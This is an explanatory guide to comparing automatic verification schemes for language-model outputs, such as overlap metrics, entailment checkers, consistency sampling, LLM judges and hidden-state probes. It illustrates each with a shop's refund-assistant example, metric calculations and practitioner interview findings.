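# How to Compare and Choose Verification Schemes for Language Model Outputs

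## What output verification is and how the main schemes work

Output verification means automatically checking text that a language model has written. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the text is true or consistent with the documents the model received. Researchers usually call a fluent but unfounded statement a hallucination. A careful person can catch many hallucinations, but a service that answers thousands of questions a day needs a program to do most of the checking.

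Suppose an online shop's support assistant answers customers from a written refund policy. A customer wants a refund for opened headphones that arrived two weeks ago. Search software retrieves the relevant passage of the policy: "Customers may return items within 30 days of delivery. Unopened items qualify for a full refund. Opened items qualify for store credit only." The assistant replies: "You can still return the headphones, because they arrived less than 30 days ago. You will get a full refund." The assistant is right that the customer can return the headphones but wrong about the full refund, because they have been opened. How could a program detect this error?

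The language model that wrote the reply is the *generator*. The program that checks the reply is the *verifier*, which may itself be a language model. Its *verdict* can be a pass or fail, a score, or a report of defects. Most verifiers need something to compare the reply with, such as a *reference*, which is an answer that someone knows or assumes to be correct. For example, a staff member might have written "You can return the headphones, but you will get store credit." A verifier may also use the *source*, which is the material the reply must be consistent with. Here the source is both the policy passage and the customer's remark that the box is open.

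### Comparing the reply with a reference

The simplest verifier tests whether two strings are identical. It would reject the faulty reply, but also every correct reply that differs from the reference by a word, so developers reserve it for short answers in a fixed format. The shop could have the assistant enter one of three codes (refund, credit, none) in a field and compare only the code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifiers used in model training, describes the usual routine. The verifier extracts the final answer, normalises it, then tests whether it is equivalent to the reference using string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic algebra. Normalising matters because the same number can be written as different strings, such as "1/2" and "0.5".

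Rules can also work without a reference answer. For example, a checker can run generated code against unit tests. The shop could fail any reply that contains the word "refund" when the order record shows an opened box, though this rule would also fail the correct reply "you cannot get a refund".

Word-overlap scores give partial credit by counting the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the output shares with the reference. The faulty reply has 20 words, and 8 of them match words in the 11-word reference, so its precision is 8/20, or 0.40. Its recall is 8/11, or 0.73. It misses "but", "store" and "credit", and a word count gives "credit" no more weight than "the".

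BLEU, the best-known score of this kind, comes from machine translation. Papineni (2002) explained in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that it computes precision for n-grams of one to four words, takes their geometric mean, and multiplies by a brevity penalty so that a very short output cannot score well just by containing a few safe words. An output identical to a reference scores 1. If any of the four precisions is zero, the whole score is zero. The refund reply scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. BLEU normally pools its counts over a whole test set, where a precision is rarely zero, and a smoothed variant exists for single sentences. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a related set of measures for summaries. They emphasize recall, which is how much of a human-written summary the output covers, and they count word sequences and word pairs as well as n-grams.

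BERTScore replaces identical words with similar ones. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give every token its own embedding, computed in context, so that "credit" in "store credit" gets a different list from "credit" in "credit to the team". The score then takes three steps:

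1. For each token in the reference, find the most similar token in the output. The average of these similarities is the recall.
2. For each token in the output, find the most similar token in the reference. That average is the precision.
3. Combine the two into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R).

Similarity here means cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way. In the refund case, "credit" would probably pair with "refund" because their meanings are close, so the error that matters to the customer might lower the reply's score very little.

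Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the score over a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then rescale each score R to (R − b)/(1 − b). With a baseline of 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 becomes 0.40. Rescaling does not change the ranking of outputs, but a reader who does not know whether a tool reports raw or rescaled scores can badly misjudge them.

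### Checking the reply against the source

Most customer questions have no reference answer, but the policy is always available. An entailment model (also called an NLI model, for natural language inference) takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows that using the whole source as the premise and the whole output as the hypothesis can miss an unsupported sentence. In its example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no support in the four-sentence source document. Given both texts whole, the entailment model returned a 0.91 probability of support.

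Their remedy was to compare individual sentences. Four document sentences and three summary sentences make twelve pairs. For each summary sentence, the method keeps the highest support value from any document sentence, here 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and then averages these to get 0.67. The bad sentence is the one with 0.04. This version is zero-shot, meaning it works on a new task without labelled examples or training for that task. A second version sorts all the support values for each summary sentence into 50 bins and passes the counts to a small trained layer, because one stray value can distort a maximum.

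*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a model trained specifically for this job. It takes one sentence and one document and labels the sentence supported or unsupported. With several retrieved documents, support from any one of them is enough. The method assumes that each sentence makes sense on its own, but "You will get a full refund" doesn't mention the opened box, so it can look well supported by "Unopened items qualify for a full refund". An extra step can rewrite the sentence to stand alone, as "A customer who opened the headphones will get a full refund". The third sentence of the policy contradicts this version. A developer who passes the verifier only the policy, and not the customer's message, leaves out the fact that the box was opened, which is needed to detect the error.

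A claim can also be true without being supported by the source. If the assistant added that store credit never expires, a source check should flag the sentence even if it were true, because the passage doesn't include that claim. This is the right behaviour for a shop that wants its assistant to keep to the policy.

### Sampling more answers

Stability-based schemes ask the generator the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of correctness, so they can work without a reference or a source. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) argues that a model that has learned a fact will tend to repeat it, while invented details will differ from one sample to the next. The paper tests this idea on biographical passages that GPT-3 wrote from memory.

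SelfCheckGPT scores the original reply sentence by sentence. Manakul and colleagues drew 20 further samples, with the randomness setting turned up so the samples could differ. In one variant, a language model receives a sentence and one sample and answers yes or no to whether the sample supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over all samples, and a high score means high risk. If 14 of 20 new replies to the headphones question offer store credit and 6 offer a full refund, "You will get a full refund" scores 14/20, or 0.70. The sentence about the 30 days, which all the samples support, scores 0.

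Other variants change only the comparison. One uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, then averages those probabilities. Another uses BERTScore to find the most similar sentence in each sample, averages those similarity scores and subtracts the average from 1. Others use multiple-choice questions or n-gram statistics.

CheckEmbed drops the sentence as its unit. Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024), in *CheckEmbed*, argue that newer embedding models can represent a whole passage in one vector, which earlier ones did poorly. Their scheme has four steps:

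1. Put the question to the generator k times, each time without sight of the earlier answers.
2. Turn each whole answer into a single embedding.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of answers. Ten answers give 45 pairs.
4. Arrange the similarities in a square table, which can be displayed as a heatmap, and summarise it in one number or two, such as the mean and the standard deviation.

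If a reference exists, it can be included as one more answer. For the headphones question, a good embedding model would give high similarity among the store-credit replies and among the full-refund replies, but lower similarity between the two groups. These scores can show that the generator's answers are inconsistent, but they don't identify the sentence at fault. Besta and colleagues offer a rule of thumb, which is to trust the answer when the mean similarity is above about 0.9 and the standard deviation is below about 0.05. Their own example of a confident answer has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.06, slightly above that limit, so the thresholds are better read as illustrations than as settings.

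Both schemes measure the generator's consistency without checking its output against the policy. If the assistant misread the passage the same way every time, all the samples would promise a refund, SelfCheckGPT would score the sentence at 0, and CheckEmbed's heatmap would be evenly warm.

### Prompting a judge

A judge is a language model prompted to assess an output. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's review of some two dozen papers, describes three uses. Direct scoring assesses one output alone, pairwise comparison picks the better of two, and reference-based judging measures how close an output is to a known answer. Direct scoring suits the refund reply because the reply either agrees with the policy or does not. The prompt would contain the policy, the customer's message and the reply, and end by asking whether the policy supports every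 statement in the reply, yes or no.

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) presents an early and influential design. Its prompt describes the task and defines a criterion, such as the coherence of a summary on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge model first generates a list of evaluation steps from this prompt. It then receives the prompt, the steps, the input and the output, and fills in a form with a score.

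Liu and colleagues found that judges kept returning the same whole number, often 3, which left many outputs tied. So they weighted each possible score by the probability the judge assigned to it:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

A judge that gives probability 0.1 to a 2, 0.6 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4 returns the weighted average, 3.2. These probabilities were not available from GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled its score 20 times and used the frequencies instead. A judge is flexible because its prompt can include any criterion a developer can write down. But its score is still the output of a language model, so it can have the same kinds of error as the reply it assesses, and it may be biased towards related models.

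### Reading the generator's own signals

The schemes described so far use only text. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, calls text-only methods black-box and distinguishes two further levels of access to the generator.

Gray-box detectors use the probabilities that the generator assigned to its own tokens. A flat distribution, in which many continuations were about equally likely, suggests a guess. Manakul and colleagues tried several measures, including the average and the maximum of −log p over the tokens of a sentence. The maximum belongs to the least likely token. Suppose the six words of "You will get a full refund" had probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.98. With natural logarithms, the average is 0.28 and the maximum is 0.92, for "full". Here the maximum points to the right word, but a low probability can equally mean that there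 were several good ways to phrase the answer. Semantic entropy, another method in the benchmark, addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring uncertainty over the groups.

White-box detectors read the generator's hidden states, the numbers that its layers compute on the way to each token. A typical example is SAPLMA, a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes in detail. The probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It takes the activations that a statement produces in one layer of the language model and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the statement is to be true. For each of two open models, Azaria and Mitchell trained separate probes on five layers, ranging from the 16th to the 32nd, which is the last. To check that a probe had learned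 more than the subject matter, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth. A probe like this must be trained on statements labelled true or false, whereas most gray-box methods need no training.

### Two kinds of error, and a trap in the vocabulary

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* occurs when it passes a defective output, such as the refund promise, which then reaches the customer and misleads them. A *false rejection* occurs when it flags a sound output and sends it to a human colleague unnecessarily.

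Most papers use "false positive" and "false negative" instead, and the meaning of these terms depends on what the paper counts as positive. Li and colleagues are looking for hallucinations, so their false positive is a sound answer wrongly flagged as a hallucination, which is a false rejection. Gupta and Joshi study verifiers that reward correct answers during training, so their false positive is a wrong answer that earns the reward, which is a false acceptance.

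Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems. A false positive here is a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, so the verifier was mainly too lenient. Detection papers use the term for a correct answer flagged as wrong, so a reader used to them would think the verifier was too strict.

A paper's topic doesn't reliably show which class it treats as positive either. Laban and colleagues aim to detect inconsistent summaries, yet they label the *consistent* ones positive. *MiniCheck* gives supported sentences the label 1, but it also says that a low false positive rate matters because most generated statements are correct. That reasoning only makes sense if a false positive is a correct statement wrongly flagged. It is safer to find the sentence that defines the positive class and convert every figure to the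 same convention before comparing them.

### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

Suppose the shop's assistant writes 1,000 replies, of which 100 are defective, and a verifier returns these verdicts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective replies | 70 | 30 (false acceptances) | 100 |
| Sound replies | 90 (false rejections) | 810 | 900 |

The verifier is right 880 times out of 1,000, an accuracy of 0.88. A program that passed every output would be right 900 times. When defects are rare, passing everything gives high accuracy, so many papers report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of defective outputs flagged and the share of sound outputs passed. The verifier's balanced accuracy is (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80, while the program that passes everything gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, which is chance level. Laban and colleagues chose this measure because the share of consistent summaries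 in their six datasets ranged from about 6% to 91%.

Balanced accuracy is also useful for spotting verifiers that recognise one kind of output much better than the other. The review of judges cites a test in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, recognised over 95% of consistent summaries but only 30 to 60% of inconsistent ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore roughly 0.63 to 0.78, much lower than the 95% alone would suggest.

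Balanced accuracy requires pass-or-fail verdicts, but most of the schemes above return a score, so someone has to choose a threshold. *MiniCheck* uses 0.5 by default. Laban and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each dataset on labelled examples, which a new deployment may not have.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random defective output gets a higher risk score than a random sound one, and again 0.5 is chance. For example, if three defective replies have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four sound ones have 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all four sound scores, and the 0.6 and the 0.4 are each higher than three, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. On the same seven replies, balanced accuracy is 0.71 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.88 with a threshold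 of 0.35. A good AUROC therefore means that a useful threshold may exist, but it doesn't identify that threshold. If a verifier returns only pass or fail, and ties count as half, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

The direction of the score also needs checking, because a high score means risky output in SelfCheckGPT and in Li and colleagues' benchmark but good output in BERTScore, SummaC and CheckEmbed.

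### Inputs and verdicts of each family

The families differ in cost, among other things, but the first practical difference is what a developer must be able to supply. Every scheme in the table also needs the output.

| Family | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match and rule-based checkers | A reference, a rule or a set of tests | Pass or fail |
| Word overlap (BLEU, ROUGE) | One or more references | Overlap score |
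| Token-embedding comparison (BERTScore) | A reference | Precision, recall and F1 similarity |
| Entailment checks (SummaC, MiniCheck) | The source | Support score, or a supported/unsupported label for each sentence |
| Stability-based, by sentence (SelfCheckGPT) | Further answers to the same question | Risk score for each sentence |
| Stability-based, by whole answer (CheckEmbed) | Further answers to the same question; optionally a reference | Table of similarities and a summary score |
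| Prompted judges (G-Eval) | Written criteria, usually with the question and source; optionally a reference or a rival output | Score, yes or no, or a preference, with an explanation if the prompt requests one |
| Token-probability detectors | The generator's token probabilities; for some methods, further answers | Risk score |
| Hidden-state detectors (SAPLMA) | The generator's internal activations; usually labelled examples for training | Score for how likely the statement is to be true or false |

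## Turning a need into requirements

Before comparing schemes, a developer has to decide what will happen when the verifier returns its verdict, because a verifier that works well for one purpose can work badly for another. Four actions are common:

| Action | What it demands of the verifier |
|---|---|
| Block the answer | A pass-or-fail verdict before the customer sees the answer, and few false rejections, since each one withholds a sound answer |
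| Send the answer to a person | Few enough flags for the staff to handle, and preferably a pointer to the suspect sentence |
| Rank models | Equal strictness toward every model; speed hardly matters |
| Reward a model in training | Cheap verdicts on a huge number of outputs, and very few false acceptances, since training reinforces whatever earns the reward |

An inaccurate verifier can still rank models correctly if it is equally strict with each of them. Suppose model A gets 10% of its answers wrong and model B gets 8% wrong. A verifier that flags 70% of each model's wrong answers, and no correct ones, reports error rates of 7% and 5.6%. Both figures are too low, but B still ranks first. If the verifier instead flags 70% of A's wrong answers and 95% of B's, it reports 7% and 7.6%, which ranks A first even though it makes more errors.

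Many teams measure outputs before thinking about how they will act on the results. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, most of them using other companies' models. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One practitioner worked on governance for case management software, where her team measured groundedness, meaning whether an answer rests on the documents the customer provided. She asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

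### Conditions and trade-offs

Once the action is clear, the developer can sort the requirements into two lists. The first contains conditions a scheme must meet. A requirement belongs there if the developer would reject a scheme that failed it, even if the scheme were perfect in every other way. The second contains qualities where more is better, but the developer may accept weakness in one for strength in another.

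A single weighted score hides this difference. Suppose a developer with no reference answers rates schemes from 0 to 10 on six criteria, one of which is whether the scheme works without references. A scheme that needs references gets 0 on that criterion and 9 on the other five, for an average of 7.5. It beats a scheme with 7 on all six, even though the developer can't run it. Some requirements belong on both lists. For example, a shop might reject any verifier that takes more than three seconds, and treat any further speed as a minor advantage.

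Practitioners generally seem to check whether a measurement tool suits their purpose before they consider whether they can use its results. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people who evaluate systems for harms such as stereotyping or demeaning a social group. All 12 had turned down tools that they thought did not measure the right thing or were not specific enough to their system. Only after a tool had met those two conditions did most of them consider whether they could understand its results and act on them. Reliability, meaning similar results under similar use, rarely decided the matter, and Harvey and colleagues suspect this is because tools usually failed on something else first.

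Practical limits also ruled out some tools. One interviewee's company had agreed not to disclose customers' data to outsiders, which made many public tools a security problem. Two others sometimes avoided tools that call a language model repeatedly, because live checking didn't leave enough time or tokens.

These findings are suggestive but not representative. The interviewers asked about seven qualities they had listed in advance, so people would be expected to talk about those seven. Recruitment was also difficult (73 cold emails produced one interview), and Harvey and colleagues think their sample leans toward people who had run into problems.

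### Requirements for the refund assistant

One data scientist in the 2026 interviews derived requirements with system-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering. A team starts with the outcomes it wants to avoid, identifies the hazards that could lead to them, and turns the hazards into constraints and then product requirements. Each test corresponds to a requirement, so a failed test shows which requirement the product did not meet.

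For the online shop, the outcome to avoid is a customer relying on a refund that the policy doesn't allow. The hazard is a reply that contradicts the policy, given the facts in the customer's message. Suppose the shop decides to send suspect replies to a member of staff before the customer sees them. It also has no labelled replies yet, and it rents its generator through an interface that returns only text. The conditions are then:

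- The scheme works without a reference answer, because new questions don't come with one.
- It compares the reply with both the policy and the customer's message.
- It doesn't read the generator's token probabilities or hidden states.
- It needs no labelled examples from the shop.
- It returns a verdict within three seconds.
- It keeps customer data with suppliers the shop has approved.

The qualities to trade off are the two error rates, the price of a verdict, the work of installing and maintaining the scheme, and how precisely the verdict points to the faulty sentence.

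The shop can compare the two kinds of error by assigning a dollar cost to each. Suppose a wrong promise costs $20, a review costs $3, and staff correct every defective reply they see. The verifier from the earlier worked example flagged 70 of the 100 defective replies and 90 of the 900 sound ones. A stricter verifier might flag 90 defective replies and 270 sound ones, which gives the same balanced accuracy of 0.80.

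| | Defective replies that reach customers | Replies to review | Cost at $20 per wrong promise | Cost at $50 per wrong promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 100 | 0 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| First verifier | 30 | 160 | $1,080 | $1,980 |
| More suspicious verifier | 10 | 360 | $1,280 | $1,580 |

The first verifier is cheaper when a wrong promise costs $20, and the second, which flags more replies, is cheaper at $50. At $20, a reply is worth reviewing if its probability of being defective is above 3/20, or 0.15. If the staff can review only 200 replies per 1,000, that limit becomes a requirement and rules out the second verifier, whatever a wrong promise costs.

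### The CheckEmbed checklist

A developer can start with the criteria that Besta and colleagues use to compare their own scheme, CheckEmbed, with 13 others. They ask 14 yes-or-no questions about each scheme and mark its support as full, partial, none or unknown. Few papers set out their criteria this explicitly. The table below groups the 14 questions into needs, costs and quality of verdict, and adds what each means for the refund assistant.

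| Group | Question | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Does it work without additional training? | Condition, if the shop would have to do the training |
| Needs | Does it work without ground truth, meaning labels or references? | Condition |
| Needs | Does it work zero-shot? | Condition |
| Needs | Does it work with any language model, without access to its internals? | Condition |
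| Needs | Can it handle open-ended tasks? | Condition, because the replies are free text |
| Needs | Can it be adapted to other media, such as images? | Irrelevant |
| Costs | Is the runtime overhead negligible? | Condition up to three seconds, then a trade-off |
| Costs | Does it accept raw output without preprocessing? | Trade-off |
| Costs | Is it simple to deploy? | Trade-off |
| Quality | Can it detect errors in individual facts? | Condition, because one wrong sentence is enough to mislead a customer |
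| Quality | Is the verdict interpretable? | Trade-off |
| Quality | Can it compare two answers symmetrically? | Irrelevant, because there is only one reply |
| Quality | Does it recognise the same meaning in different words? | Trade-off |
| Quality | Is it free of bias toward the generator? | Trade-off |

This is useful as a list of questions to ask, but the marks need more caution. Besta and colleagues assigned them, and their own scheme, CheckEmbed, is the only one without a cross for "no support". They also give no threshold for partial support, so another researcher could reasonably move a mark up or down.

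The number of crosses that count against a scheme depends heavily on which questions matter to the reader. The most common cross is for other media, which 10 of CheckEmbed's 13 rivals have. It is the only cross for BARTScore and GPTScore, which both use a language model to score a text. For a reader who checks only text, these two therefore have no relevant crosses, like CheckEmbed, although some of their entries are unknown.

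Three of the questions also overlap. "No additional training" is about training beyond the language model's own, "no ground truth" is about labels and references, and "zero-shot" is about task-specific training and labelled data. A scheme that has to learn from labelled examples could therefore be marked down three times for one need. But no scheme has a cross for zero-shot use, so that question doesn't rule any out.

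The training marks seem inconsistent. SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant has a cross, presumably because its entailment model needed training. HaloCheck, another stability-based scheme, also relies on an entailment model but has no cross. CheckEmbed has no cross either, although its embedding models needed training too. A developer can download all of these models ready-made, so the cross is a poor guide to how much work a scheme takes to use.

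Other marks conflict with the paper's own text. Besta and colleagues write that SelfCheckGPT handles only closed questions, yet neither of its variants has a cross for open-ended tasks. CheckEmbed has no cross for detecting individual errors, although its scores for legal summaries became clearly distinctive only when there were more than five errors. The definition of interpretability is also vague. It includes "confidence scores" but excludes "just scalar scores", although a confidence score is normally a scalar.

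The bias column is titled "No bias toward generator", but the question in the caption is whether the method *does* prefer outputs from the model that performs the verification, which reverses the meaning of yes and no. The entries must follow the column title, because G-Eval, a prompted judge, has a cross in this column and the paper elsewhere describes it as biased. Most of the other entries in the column are unknown.

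The shop would also want to know whether a scheme checks the reply against the policy, and none of the 14 questions covers this. "No ground truth" doesn't cover it either, because a scheme that works without a reference may or may not use the source. CheckEmbed, the scheme with no crosses, doesn't use the source, so it fails one of the shop's conditions.

### Accuracy, the missing column

The checklist also doesn't show how often a scheme is right. The same paper measures this, and the results look quite different from the checklist marks. One test used the 238 GPT-3 biography passages from the SelfCheckGPT paper. Human annotators had labelled every sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate. Besta and colleagues converted these labels to 1, 0.5 and 0, averaged them for each passage, and compared the averages with each scheme's scores.

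They report two correlations, multiplied by 100. Pearson correlation is 100 when a scheme's scores rise in a perfectly straight line with the human scores, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Spearman correlation measures only how closely the scheme's ranking of the passages matches the annotators' ranking.

| Scheme | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 74.1 | 73.8 |
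| CheckEmbed, best of six embedding models | 73.6 | 76.2 |
| CheckEmbed, weakest of six | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore | 57.4 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with the original biography | 36.0 | 35.8 |

SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant has six crosses in the checklist, more than most of its rivals, and the highest Pearson correlation. CheckEmbed has no crosses and a Pearson score of 73.6, half a point lower, but it leads on Spearman and is reportedly much faster. Its Pearson score is slightly favorable because it comes from the best of six embedding models using 16 samples per passage. With all 20 available samples, the score is 72.9. None of these gaps is large enough to decide between the two schemes.

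The comparison also leaves out the version of SelfCheckGPT that prompts a language model. Besta and colleagues acknowledge that this version did best in the original SelfCheckGPT evaluation, but they judged it too expensive because it could require tens of thousands of calls.

The judge's poor result is less damning given its prompt. GPT-4o received only the biography and had to rely on its memory of the person's life, whereas CheckEmbed and SelfCheckGPT could compare many samples. The prompt also asked the judge to rate "how hallucinated" the text was, even though 100 meant completely correct, and told it to output only the number.

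However, missing information can't be the whole explanation. When Besta and colleagues added the original biography, GPT-4o's correlation fell to 36.0, while the smaller GPT-4o mini's rose from 27.1 to 45.0. Access to the source should make the task much easier, so the prompt or the scale may be at fault. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute inconsistent judging to subjective criteria combined with rating scales, and propose breaking the assessment into yes-or-no questions instead. The 39.7 correlation comes from one older model with one weak prompt, so it is a poor reason to reject judges in general.

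A second test in the paper raises more concern about CheckEmbed itself. It uses RAGTruth, a collection of answers that language models wrote from supplied material. The test set for one task, turning structured data into prose, has 900 answers, and the published recall figures imply that 321 of them belong to the positive class. Four of the six CheckEmbed variants had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.3567, which is 321/900. These variants must therefore have put all 900 answers in the positive class, which is no better than chance.

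The best F1 scores were higher on the other two tasks, at 0.854 for summaries and 0.893 for question answering, but a program that put every answer in the positive class would have scored 0.872 and 0.902. CheckEmbed's scores ranked the biographies well, but here they did not produce the useful pass-or-fail verdicts that the shop needs.

### How practitioners choose

The 2026 interviews show that people who build products often choose by criteria that don't appear in the CheckEmbed checklist. Van der Maden and colleagues held the interviews online between February and May 2025, coded the transcripts by theme and identified ten practices:

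| Practice | Interviewees, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Working with domain experts | 15 |
| Turning broad aims into testable criteria | 14 |
| Choosing metrics on practical grounds | 14 |
| Running automated tests | 13 |
| Agreeing within the team on what to measure | 13 |
| Trying the system out informally ("vibe checks") | 12 |
| Building reusable tools from improvised methods | 11 |
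| Arguing for time and money for evaluation | 10 |
| Documenting methods | 6 |

When choosing metrics, people repeatedly considered whether they could act on the results and communicate them easily. One data scientist picked measurements that he could do something to improve and could interpret easily. Another chose F1 because it gave colleagues one number to follow, even if they didn't know what F1 was. The team with the groundedness score chose it partly because product managers could understand it.

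These reasons are sensible, but a number that is easy to communicate can still lead to the wrong choice. If defective replies are the positive class, the shop's first verifier has an F1 of 0.54 and the second, which flags more replies, has 0.39. The first verifier has the higher F1 whether a wrong promise costs $20 or $50, but the second is cheaper at $50. The shop would do better to report the expected cost per 1,000 replies, which is also one number and is easier for a manager to understand.

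Only three of the 19 used judges, for instance to check whether a chatbot's answers followed from the retrieved information. Others had considered judges and decided against them. The data scientist who derived requirements from hazards called them an untraceable "black box", which fits his aim of tracing every failed test to a particular requirement. Traceability was close to a condition for him, but the shop can treat it as a trade-off, because a staff member will read every flagged reply anyway and will mainly need some extra time when a flag is unexplained.

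## References, source documents and open-ended tasks

The refund assistant needs a scheme that works without reference answers, because new questions don't come with any. Other systems have more material to check an output against, and some have less. There are four situations:

| What the developer has | Example | Schemes this allows |
|---|---|---|
| The one correct answer | The right code (refund, credit, none) for a test question | Exact match and rules; a judge that sees the reference |
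| One acceptable answer out of many | A human-written summary of an article | BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore; CheckEmbed with the reference as an extra answer; a judge that sees the reference |
| Only the source | The refund policy and the customer's message | Entailment models; a judge that sees the source |
| Neither | A biography that the generator wrote from memory | Stability-based schemes; detectors that read token probabilities or hidden states; a judge that relies on its own knowledge |

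The schemes in the last row also run when there is a reference or a source, but most of them ignore it.

The same system can have references in one setting and only a source document in another. The shop has only the source while a customer is waiting, but it can write references for a fixed set of test questions and run those questions before each update. A free-text reply can also contain a part that has only one correct answer. The assistant could word its reply about the headphones in many ways, but the policy allows only store credit.

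### What references cost

Writing references by hand takes a lot of staff time. If a staff member needs ten minutes for each one, 300 test questions take 50 hours, and someone has to go through them again whenever the refund policy changes. Marking outputs by hand takes even more time in the long run, because each new batch has to be marked. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had three graduate students mark 900 answers each, and used only 100 questions per dataset because of the effort.

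Language models can write references cheaply. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, paid about $40 for 60,000 of them, less than a tenth of a cent each. A cheap judge can then use one reference to check many outputs. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had GPT-5.6 write one reference per question and had Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, check sixteen responses against it. This cost about half a cent per question, compared with 8.3 cents when GPT-5.6 judged the responses itself with reasoning on.

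Live checking benefits less from reference answers, because there is only one reply per question to check. Also, if a model can write a refund answer reliable enough to check the assistant's reply against, the shop could send that answer to the customer instead.

### What a judge gains from the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested whether a good enough judge can work without the source. The study kept the judge and its instructions the same and changed only the material the judge was given.

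In one of their examples, a user asked the average cost of adding a storey to a home. The generator had three retrieved passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts, understandably, since the reply is cautious and well written. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a price range per square foot.

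The clearest figures come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 of these claims, 100 from each of its eleven datasets, to three judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Balanced accuracy rose from between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, not far above chance, to between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Opus costs 10 times as much as Gemini per output token and 17 times as much per input token, but even the weakest judge with the document beat the best judge without it by 0.19.

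A more capable model may have learned more public facts, but it can't detect a contradiction with a passage that isn't in its prompt. No judge has learned a small shop's refund policy from training, so the shop is right to require a scheme that gives the judge the policy.

The gain isn't universal. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on one set of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, where the judge seemed unable to use so much text. For translations out of English, adding the source text lowered the share of errors found by 7 to 11 points.

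The source given to the judge also has to be the right one. On question-answering examples from RAGTruth, the collection of answers written from supplied material, the team counted the errors the judge reported in error-free answers, a form of false rejection. The judge reported 12.4 errors per answer with no source, 7.5 with the right source, and 20.9 with a source that belonged to a different question. Mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, lowering the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A shop that isn't sure which policy passage applies should therefore include several rather than risk sending only the wrong one.

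### How much of the source to include

Long sources take a lot of compute to process, so Kumar and colleagues also tested 166 RAGTruth answers using only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. The judge still found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. When they instead removed those sentences and kept the other 89%, the judge's complaints about error-free answers nearly tripled.

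With about a tenth of the source, the judge found almost all the errors it could find with the whole source. However, mistaken complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the short version missed the target the team had set in advance. This was a single run with one judge. The shop has no reason to shorten its three-sentence refund policy, but a company with a 200-page handbook could save a lot by giving the judge a shortened version.

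Trimming the source seems safer than rewriting it. When the judge restated the source in its own words before checking long summaries, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful. Spelling out in the prompt what counts as a defect also helped. In the tests on the 166 answers, it removed about 3.6 mistaken complaints per error-free answer, more than any other prompt change.

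A developer who has the source can also use an entailment model instead of a judge. Kumar and colleagues used a small entailment model to build a checker that links each claim to the sentences that support or contradict it. On RAGTruth, the checker found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the judge, and raised fewer false alarms (5.6 per error-free answer, against 7.5). But on a set of 200 pairs of summaries, it flagged 96% of the faulty summaries and 92% of the sound ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.522. An entailment model that works well on one kind of text can be useless on another, so the developer needs to test it on their own outputs.

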